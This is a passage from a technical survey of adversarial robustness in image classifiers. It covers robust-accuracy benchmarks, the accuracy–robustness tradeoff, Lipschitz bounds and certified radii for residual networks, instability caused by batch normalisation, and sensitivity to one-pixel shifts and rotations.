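| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
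| ImageNet, 4/255 | Transformer Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel, July 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Transformer Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues, 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Convolutional ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues, 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Residual ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues, 2026 |

The leading CIFAR-10 WideResNet loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and the leading CIFAR-100 one loses 33. Their accuracies under attack are 26 and 53 points below those of the best undefended networks on unaltered images, which reach 99.5% and 96.1%. On ImageNet, Swin-L loses about 17 points under perturbations half as large, which leaves it about 29 points below the best undefended network's 91.0% on unaltered images.

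The ImageNet figures are less certain. The MeanSparse result comes from AutoAttack alone, and the method's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 disappeared under adaptive attacks. A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Wu and colleagues measured the transformer figures themselves, and RobustBench had not listed them by April 2026.

Newer convolutional designs and longer training also helped. An older network, VGG13, reached a robust accuracy of 23.08% on ImageNet in *EasyRobust* (2025). Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme for newer designs in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). Their small ConvNeXt, with 28.6 million weights, reached 50.1% in the tests by Reznik and colleagues, eight points more than ResNet-101, which has 44.5 million. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, so the design alone may not explain the difference.

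### Whether stability has to cost accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that the conflict between robust and ordinary accuracy is inherent, rather than a product of poor training. Suppose, for example, that one input value indicates the correct one of two classes 95% of the time and is too large for a small perturbation to reverse. Another 10,000 values each average +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their mean indicates the correct class 99.9% of the time. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.06 can shift all 10,000 values towards the wrong class, which reduces the mean's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first value is 95% accurate with or without the perturbation, but no classifier for this task can both reach 99.9% and withstand the perturbation.

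Photographs may not resemble this task. People classify them well and hardly notice changes of 8/255, so the labels do not seem to force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the conflict may come from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the output to stay constant around each image. They considered this too strict because the correct class probabilities may change slightly as an image changes.

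Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 defended models on unaltered images with that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because about half of the matches across all the collections used only a related design, and the accuracies of the undefended networks came from different publications. The loss has also shrunk. Defended ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best undefended accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

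When a robust network and an undefended one share the same architecture, the difference in their accuracy on unaltered images can be small. On RobustBench, the undefended WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A robust version from 2023 reaches 93.69%, with a robust accuracy of 63.89%. But its training included 10 million synthetic images, which might have improved the undefended network too, so a fair comparison would give both networks the same extra images.

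The balance also depends on the training objective. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, resembles stability training but uses a calculated perturbation instead of noise. A factor β weights the penalty for differing outputs. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.21% to 93.07% on unaltered images and from 71.22% to 70.69% under attack. Combining networks can also improve the balance. MixedNUTS, which blends the scores of a robust and an ordinary network, reaches 83.08% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 41.80% under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is almost eight points higher than that of the leading single WideResNet, while its accuracy under attack is less than one point lower.

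These results show that much of the accuracy loss reported in earlier years was avoidable. They do not refute Tsipras and colleagues, because every robust network is still less accurate on unperturbed images than the best undefended ones.

### Perturbations outside the training set

Adversarial training covers only the perturbations in the set S. Training on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per value leaves out some perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, because these can change a single value by 0.5, or 16 times the limit. It doesn't cover one-pixel shifts either, since moving a sharp edge can change a value from 0 to 1.

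In the MultiRobustBench benchmark, Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* reports that the models' worst-case performance was below random guessing. Worst-case performance is a severe measure because good results against most attacks cannot make up for failure against one. Laermann and colleagues report more encouraging results, but for average-case stability under a range of distortions.

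Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify images as people do, using generated pictures instead of small perturbations. For pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet networks, they used an image generator to create pictures that the two networks assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two classes for 1,008 pictures, with ten judgments per picture. The networks matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

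The networks' low scores are partly a result of the experiment's design. Two networks that disagree about every picture must average 50% between them, so the scores show mainly that none of the four was consistently closer to human judgement. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to create the pictures, offer a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. The pictures did not have to lie within 4/255 of any photograph, and beyond that distance adversarial training does not directly constrain the predicted class.

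## Residual blocks and limits on how far a network magnifies a change, 2013 to 2026

An adversarially trained network may still be vulnerable to a better attack. A limit on how much a network can magnify the difference between two images rules this out for every perturbation below a certain size. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large limits during training in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples. Residual networks, introduced in 2015, changed how this limit is calculated, because each block adds its input to the output of its layers.

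### How magnification builds up from layer to layer

The exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is usually unknown, but an upper limit follows from the constants of its layers. Suppose one layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2. Two images that are 0.1 apart are then at most 0.3 apart after the first layer and 0.6 apart after the second. For any two functions f and g, applied in that order,

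Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f)

and the same rule extends to any number of layers. The constant of a fully connected or convolutional layer, before its non-linear function, is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any difference. The ReLU function has a constant of 1 and so never adds to the total.

For sums, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the constants add. A residual block computes x + φ(x), and passing x on unchanged has a constant of 1, so

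‖(x + φ(x)) − (y + φ(y))‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(φ)) · ‖x − y‖.

A chain of 50 blocks with Lip(φ) = 0.1 can therefore magnify a difference by at most 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With Lip(φ) = 1, the limit is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

A similar argument gives a lower limit. If Lip(φ) is below 1, the block preserves at least a fraction 1 − Lip(φ) of any difference between two inputs, so 50 blocks with a constant of 0.1 preserve at least 0.9⁵⁰ of it, or about 0.5%. Without the skip connection, the path that carries x around φ, 50 layers with a constant of 0.1 would shrink every difference by a factor of at least 10⁵⁰. Such a network would be stable but useless, because it would give nearly the same output for every image.

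### Why a large limit does not prove instability

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Each is moderate, but multiplied together they allow a magnification of about 793,000. This figure excludes the network's normalisation steps, which have a separate limit.

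Multiplying the layers' constants can overestimate how far a network magnifies a change, because the difference that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double horizontal differences and halve vertical ones, and the next might halve horizontal differences and double vertical ones. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every difference unchanged. For 25 such pairs, the product is about 10¹⁵, while the true constant is 1.

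The product of the layers' limits overestimates how much a network can magnify a change, partly because the ReLU function sets some values to zero and so removes differences that the product still includes. The evidence that AlexNet is unstable comes from adversarial examples, not from this product.

### From a limit to a guaranteed radius

With a known constant L, the margin guarantees that no perturbation can change the prediction below a radius of

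margin / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which a perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε raises one score by Lε/√2 and lowers the other by the same amount. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) uses the simpler but more cautious margin/(2L), which allows for both scores moving by the full Lε at once.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the margin alone is a poor guide. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer residual network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The network's constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for the same image. By the formula, its margin was only about 0.34, a thirtieth of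 ResNet-56's, but its guaranteed radius was more than three times the size of the perturbation that made ResNet-56 fail.

The radius is still small. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.24, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacks in the usual robustness tests may change every value by up to 8 steps and can reach a norm of 1.74.

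For AlexNet, the same formula guarantees a radius of only about nine millionths, given a margin of 10 and a constant of 793,000. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet had an average ℓ2 norm of roughly 2.5, more than 250,000 times as large. The layer-by-layer limit cannot determine whether harmful perturbations exist between these two sizes.

Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee without knowing the network's constant. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and predicts the class that wins the most votes. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published a formula for the guaranteed radius in 2019:

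(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.32.

This works because averaging over noise smooths out sharp changes in the prediction. Brau and colleagues explain that each converted vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever network produced the votes. Average-case stability under noise therefore gives a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier, but not for the original network. Each prediction requires running the network many times, and because the vote shares are estimates, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

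### A residual network as steps of a differential equation

The limit 1 + Lip(φ) depends only on the Lipschitz constant of φ, but the direction in which φ moves its input also matters. If φ(x) = −0.1x, the block shrinks every difference between inputs by a tenth, although the limit allows differences to grow by a tenth. Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto took direction into account in 2017 by comparing residual networks with differential equations, and they used the comparison to design stable residual networks.

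A differential equation of the form dx/dt = X(x) gives the velocity X(x) of a point at each position x. Euler's method follows the point approximately, in short steps of length h:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h · X(xₙ)

This is a residual block with φ = hX. The depth of the network corresponds to time, and two similar images correspond to two points that start close together. The network is stable if the points stay close.

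Let d be the difference between two points and e the difference between their velocities. The squared distance between the points changes at a rate of 2e·d, where e·d is the sum of the products of matching entries. The product e·d is negative if the points approach each other, zero if they only circle each other, and positive if they separate. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if e·d ≤ ν‖d‖² for every pair of points, their distance after time t is at most exp(νt) times their initial distance, so it never grows if ν ≤ 0.

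A residual network takes steps of finite length, however. After one Euler step, the squared distance is

‖d‖² + 2h(e·d) + h²‖e‖².

The last term is never negative, so a step can increase the distance even where the differential equation would keep it constant. The table shows how much 50 identical blocks magnify a difference when φ moves points outward, sideways or inward. Within each column, φ has the same Lipschitz constant c.

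| Direction of φ | Magnification with c = 0.1 | Magnification with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outward, φ(x) = cx | 117 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sideways, φ(x) = x turned by 90 degrees, times c | 1.28 | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Inward, φ(x) = −cx | 0.005 | 0 |

Only the outward case reaches the limit from the product rule. In the sideways case, the differential equation makes points circle at a constant distance, but each Euler step moves them along a straight line and so slightly outward. The resulting growth is small when the steps are short and large when they are long. Stability requires a short enough step as well as a suitable direction, because even an inward step can magnify differences if it is too long. For example, a block with φ(x) = −3x turns x into −2x and doubles every difference.

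### Residual layers that never magnify a difference

Both conditions hold for a block of the form

x − h · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

where W is a weight matrix, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants and σ is the ReLU function. Using W twice, with a minus sign, makes the block take a step downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped function, and two points that follow the slope of such a function never move apart. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that the block's constant is at most 1 if h is no larger than 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W.

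When W has a single row w, b = 0 and the step is the largest permitted, the block leaves a point x where it is if w·x is negative, because the ReLU outputs zero. If w·x is positive, the block reflects x across the plane perpendicular to w. For w = (3, 4), for example, it moves the point (3, 4) to (−3, −4). Like folding a sheet of paper, this can bring two points closer together but never moves them farther apart.

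With several rows, one step length for all of them can be wasteful. Take the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). The first requires h to be at most 0.02, so the second moves its points by only 2% of their distance from the fold line, far short of a full fold. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, which Alexandre Araujo and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by giving each row its own step length:

x − 2WᵀD⁻¹σ(Wx + b)

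D is a diagonal matrix with one entry per row of W. Each entry is the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of WWᵀ, so it grows with that row's size and its overlap with the other rows. In the example, the entries are 100 and 1, and both rows produce a full fold.

To see why the constant is at most 1, let d be the difference between two inputs, v = Wd the resulting difference before the ReLU, and u the difference after it. The squared length of the output difference is

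‖d‖² − 4uᵀD⁻¹v + 4uᵀD⁻¹(WWᵀ)D⁻¹u.

The entries of D are large enough that replacing WWᵀ with D can only increase the last term, so that term is at most 4uᵀD⁻¹u. The ReLU never enlarges or reverses a difference, so 4uᵀD⁻¹u is at most 4uᵀD⁻¹v. The last two terms therefore add up to zero or less, so the length of the output difference is at most that of d.

A stack of any number of these layers also has a constant of at most 1, and W can take any values during training. However, as Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) point out in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, SLL allows only one inner layer in φ, whereas ordinary residual blocks have several. They derived a version with more inner layers and reported accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL, but on 121 tabular datasets rather than images.

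### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen ε. It can underestimate true robust accuracy, because the guaranteed radius may be smaller than the actual distance to the decision boundary. Robust accuracy measured by attacks can be too high, so for the same network and perturbation size, true robust accuracy lies between the two measurements.

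In principle, a classifier can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. Any two-class classifier can be rewritten so that an image's score is its distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The predictions stay the same, and the new score has a constant of 1 because moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the boundary by at most that much. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have scores of this kind, for which the guaranteed radius equals the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

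A network with a constant of 1 can classify an image correctly and still have a margin near zero, which makes the certificate useless. Training therefore has to widen the margins, for instance by penalising every image whose margin is below √2 · Lε. With a constant of 1 and a target radius of 0.24, that threshold is 0.34. Many training methods also smooth the penalty with a temperature setting. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces accuracy on unaltered images more sharply.

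Generated training images, which also helped in adversarial training, have added up to 8% to certified accuracy. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert found in 2025 that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%. Standard transformers are harder to certify because their attention mechanism has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

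A certificate can also be wrong if the software that computes it is faulty. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate of L is too small and the guaranteed radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues tested a published certification program and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

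Rounding causes further errors, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which should never fall as its input rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it returns a slightly lower value for 15.000003 than for 15. The paper also tests eight tools that check program code directly, including its rounding, on 912 small neural network programs with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

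### Normalisation layers that magnify small differences

Limits on the weights of each layer do not cover batch normalisation, which residual networks usually have between their convolutions. It rescales each feature according to the values that feature takes across a batch of images. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to make training faster and more stable. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that it can also make a network extremely sensitive to small changes in its input, even if no weight matrix magnifies them.

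Their proof covers a simplified network without skip connections. The input is a whole batch, arranged as a table with one row per image and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies the table by a weight matrix and then divides every column by its length. There is no non-linear function, and the weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that they only rotate or reflect and so preserve every distance. The main theorem states that for every depth m, some choice of such weights gives a network with a constant of at least

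C · e^(γm)

where C and γ are positive and do not depend on the depth. Unlike the product for AlexNet, this is a lower limit, so pairs of inputs that the network magnifies this much must exist.

A batch of two images with two features shows how this can happen. The first image has features 1 and 1, and the second has 0 and 0, so the two feature columns of the table are identical. Changing the second image's second feature to 0.001 creates a small angle between the columns. If each layer rotates the features by 30 degrees and then rescales the columns to length 1, the tangent of this angle doubles in every layer. This happens because the rotation leaves one column shorter than the other, and rescaling the shorter column to length 1 magnifies the difference it contains. After ten layers, the angle is about 46 degrees, while the columns of the unchanged batch are still identical.

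In general, the construction pairs a batch in which some columns are exact combinations of others with a nearby batch in which they are not. Soleymani and colleagues also use it to produce a classification error. With a suitable final layer, the network classifies the original batch with a margin that does not shrink with depth, but a perturbation that shrinks exponentially with depth is enough to change the prediction.

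The theorem is about the worst case. In a numerical test with two features, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but for randomly chosen nearby pairs, even the 95th percentile of the magnification stayed nearly flat. The proof also requires the network to compute the column lengths from the batch it is processing. Once trained, a network normally uses averages stored during training instead, so batch normalisation becomes a fixed rescaling of each feature. The layer can still magnify differences, but not through the mechanism in the proof.

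To look for a related effect in trained networks, Soleymani and colleagues added four types of noise to images. They treated each image as a matrix, in which a few patterns of rows and columns typically account for most of the image. One type of noise changed only the strength of the patterns already present. The other three varied independently by pixel, by row or by column, and could add new patterns. All four had the same overall strength before values outside the allowed range were cut off. On a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, the noise limited to existing patterns harmed accuracy, confidence and margins substantially less than the other three. Results were consistent for small convolutional networks with batch normalisation trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

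These experiments fit the theory but are weak evidence that normalisation is the cause. The theorem concerns the columns of a batch, whereas the experiments changed the patterns within single images. A network without normalisation might also cope better with noise that resembles the image than with noise that adds fine detail everywhere. Soleymani and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier work. Angus Galloway, Thomas Tanay and colleagues argued in 2019 that batch normalisation is a cause of adversarial vulnerability, and Haotao Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that removing it improves adversarial training.

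### What depth, width and skip connections change

Skip connections make deep networks easier to train. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained several small networks to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking spirals. A plain network with two layers reached an accuracy of 79%, but one with 12 layers reached only 51%, hardly better than guessing. A residual network with 12 layers classified every test point correctly. In the deep plain network, the gradients shrank almost to nothing as they passed back through the layers, so the early layers could not learn. These results concern the stability of training and provide little evidence about whether a trained network's predictions stay the same when its input changes slightly.

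Ordinary residual networks have shown no clear advantage over plain convolutional networks in resisting small image changes. Universal perturbations changed ResNet-152's predictions about as often as those of plain convolutional networks, and the undefended WideResNet on RobustBench loses all its accuracy under attack. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of skip connections, because the networks also differ in depth, width and training.

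Studies of networks with a limited Lipschitz constant are more favourable to residual connections. Prach and colleagues compared layers with a constant of 1 in 2024 and found that a residual term improved performance. Two theoretical results partly explain this. Cem Anil and colleagues showed in 2019 that plain ReLU networks with limited weights cannot represent even the absolute value function without weakening their gradients, and proposed replacing the ReLU with a function that sorts values. Davide Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual networks with a constant of 1 can keep the ReLU and still approximate any function with that constant, at least for functions with a single output. The limit 1 + Lip(φ) allows a residual block to magnify changes, but φ can be designed so that the block never moves two points further apart.

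Depth has no fixed effect either. Layers with a constant of 1 can form a network of any depth without magnifying a difference, whereas the network in the normalisation proof can become exponentially less stable as layers are added. Extra width does not rule out that instability, since the two-feature construction fits inside any wider network. Adversarial training has generally worked better with larger networks, although the best of them also had more training images. A wider network has more capacity to learn a stable solution, but training may not find one.

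Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may change its prediction when a photograph moves slightly. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, the change at each colour pixel along the edge has an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.7. For an edge 30 pixels long, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is about 9.5, roughly 40 times the certified radius of 0.24 in the CIFAR-10 example.

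## One-pixel shifts, rotations and rescalings, measured from 2017

In 2017 and 2018, two groups measured how rotating, shifting or resizing an image, with no other change, affects a network's predictions. Researchers at MIT searched for the most harmful combination of rotation and shift for each image. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss, in Jerusalem, shifted or resized images by a single pixel without searching for the most harmful change.

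### The most harmful rotation and shift

Fawzi and Frossard observed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts can cause errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how far accuracy falls under the worst of these transformations. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees, then shifted it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They filled the gaps with black pixels. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, but these transformations count as small because a person still recognises the object.

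Each transformation is described by only three numbers: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. A search can therefore try a grid of combinations, which is impossible when thousands of pixel values can change separately. The grid had 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of every image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all of them correctly. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with two searches that needed less computation. One tried ten random transformations and kept the one on which the network did worst, and the other followed the gradient for 200 steps. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

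| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Grid search, both | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

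Transformations that cause errors are common. On CIFAR-10, trying ten random ones was enough to make the network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly. The gradient search did no better than a single random transformation on CIFAR-10 and hardly better on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the training error against angle and shift for a few images and found many low peaks, and on MNIST large flat areas, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues had not found this problem with pixel perturbations, for which searches from different starting points reached similar errors. Testing robustness to rotations and shifts with gradients alone would therefore have overestimated the ImageNet network's accuracy, giving twice the figure from the grid search.

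Rotating or shifting an image also pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail because it is missing information it needs. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on these padded images. Accuracy under the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. For shifts alone, the canvas raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.2% to 83.4%, so lost or blackened pixels may account for part of the original drop there. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 28.0%.

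Adversarial training on pixel perturbations gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. The accuracy of an MNIST network trained this way fell from 98.7% to 1.2% under the grid search, a larger drop than the ordinary network's. Combining pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the two kinds of change exploit different weaknesses.

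Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid search to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search reached only 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points to 66.0%. A better method, based on adversarial training, tried ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the largest error. The ImageNet network then reached 52.8% under the grid search and kept its accuracy of 76% on unaltered images, but training took about six times as long. Having the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each image and choosing the most frequent answer raised the best results to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The grid search still lowered the best ImageNet network's accuracy by about 20 points.

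### One pixel, without a search

The shifts in the ImageNet grid were 12 pixels apart, and the search picked out the worst combination for each image. Azulay and Weiss measured average-case stability under a much smaller change. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images and six trained networks that anyone could download from two software packages: VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. All of them except VGG16 have connections that skip layers. They fixed each change in advance, without consulting the network, using four procedures:

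- **Crop:** take a random square from the photograph, as in ordinary training, resize it to the network's input size, and repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black frame:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black 224 by 224 image, and move it by one pixel.
- **Filled frame:** do the same, but replace the black area with a smooth continuation of the nearby colours.
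- **Rescaling:** keep the small photograph in place on the black background and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

A person cannot see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs. For each pair, Azulay and Weiss recorded whether the predicted class changed and by how much the probability of the original top class rose or fell. The journal version, which Azulay and Weiss published in 2019, gives these figures for five of the networks:

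| Network | Class changed, crop | Class changed, black frame | Average change in probability, crop | Average change in probability, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

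The often-quoted figure of 30% therefore applies to small photographs in a larger frame and to the most sensitive Keras networks. For ordinary crops, the PyTorch networks changed their prediction about 6% of the time, even though the shifts were not chosen to cause errors. The two versions of ResNet50 differ by eight percentage points on crops, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 images, so training and implementation matter as well as the general design. In PyTorch, ResNet50 and VGG16 had almost the same rates, so residual connections gave no visible advantage.

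When a prediction changes, the network may move from a wrong class to the right one or between two wrong ones, so not every change is a new error. Some changes may also occur when two similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, are nearly tied. The average change in probability, almost 0.09, is too large for all the changes to be near-ties. However, that average includes images whose predicted class stayed the same, so it does not show how decisive the typical switch was.

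Newer designs, such as the small vision transformer tested in 2025, have the same weakness to some degree.

### Typical and unusual photographs

A small photograph in a black frame looks unlike anything in the training set, so a network may behave erratically on these images and still be stable on the kind it was trained on. Azulay and Weiss answered this objection by distinguishing full from partial invariance. Full invariance has to hold for any pattern, however strange, so the framed images are a fair test of it, and the networks failed. This doesn't settle how stable the networks are on familiar images, for which the crop figures are the better guide.

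The objection also suggested an explanation. ImageNet photographs were mostly taken by people who put their subject in the middle and filled much of the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the "Tibetan terrier" category and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. They also found a strong bias in the size and position of objects across ImageNet. Random crops during training add some variation, but training only rewards correct answers on the images the network receives. The network can reach zero training error by ignoring small shifts of centred, close-up terriers, without learning anything about a terrier in the corner of a field.

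If this is right, sensitivity should increase as images become less like the training set. Azulay and Weiss tested this by varying the size of the framed photograph. When the photograph nearly filled the frame, at about 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the prediction about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate was around 30% for the more modern networks. Unfamiliar size may not be the only cause, because a one-pixel shift is also a larger share of a smaller object, and a shrunken photograph contains less detail.

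Azulay and Weiss also ran a more direct test that used only ordinary crops. They calculated how typical each of 1,000 photographs was by comparing it with the ten most similar training images. They measured similarity as the correlation between the values that ResNet50 computes for two images just before its final layer. For the most typical photographs, both measures of sensitivity were close to zero. For the least typical, the chance that a one-pixel shift would change the prediction approached 30%, even though the network had been trained on crops of exactly this kind. The three networks tested had similar curves, as one would expect if the cause lies in the data they share.

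Typicality is strongly linked to stability, but it may not be the direct cause. Networks tend to be less confident about unusual photographs, and a less confident prediction is easier to change. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in an image predicted how stable the other networks were on it, though less well than the image's similarity to the training images did. Low confidence therefore probably accounts for some of the effect but not all of it.

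Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: on the original images, on images randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, and on images randomly enlarged and cropped. Both kinds of variation made predictions more stable, but mainly within the range of sizes used in training. The networks did not learn to ignore position in general. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained on images with edges filled in black did much worse when the edges were filled with mirrored pixels, and vice versa. Biscione and Bowers later found broader invariance in a pretrained network, but they measured average accuracy, not individual predictions.

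Besides the training data, Azulay and Weiss blame aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network subsamples its feature maps too coarsely. Aliasing explains why convolution does not provide full invariance.

### What the theory of deformations promises

Mathematicians had studied stability under movement for years before these measurements, and their results seemed to favour convolutional networks. The theory covers smooth deformations, which move each point of an image by its own amount. If τ(u) is the displacement at position u, the deformed image is x(u − τ(u)). Two numbers describe the size of the deformation: ‖τ‖, the largest displacement, and ‖∇τ‖, the largest rate at which the displacement varies across the image. A one-pixel shift moves every point equally, so ‖τ‖ is 1 and ‖∇τ‖ is 0. Stretching the image by 1% gives a ‖∇τ‖ of about 0.01, although points 100 pixels from the centre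 move by one pixel.

Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, looked for a description Φ of an image that ignores shifts altogether and changes only a little under a small deformation. He required that

‖Φ(x) − Φ(deformed x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖)

where C is a constant and Hτ contains the second derivatives of the displacement, which measure how sharply it bends.

A representation can be invariant to shifts and still be unstable when an image stretches. The power spectrum, Azulay and Weiss's example of full invariance to shifts, has this problem. A stretch of about 2% turns a pattern of 50 stripes across the image into one of 49, which appears at a different frequency in the spectrum. The same stretch turns a pattern of two stripes into one of 1.96, which is hardly a change. Because the effect is larger for finer detail, no single constant C works for all images.

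Mallat solved this with wavelets, small wave-shaped filters that each respond to a range of frequencies. The range is wider for fine detail, so a slightly stretched pattern still falls mostly within the range of the same filter. His scattering transform applies these filters at every position, takes the absolute value of the results, filters them again in the same way, and then averages the results over a window of chosen size. He proved that this description satisfies the stability condition for images of limited extent if the window is large enough. The scattering transform is a kind of convolutional network, but its filters are fixed rather than learned, and the version in the proof does not subsample.

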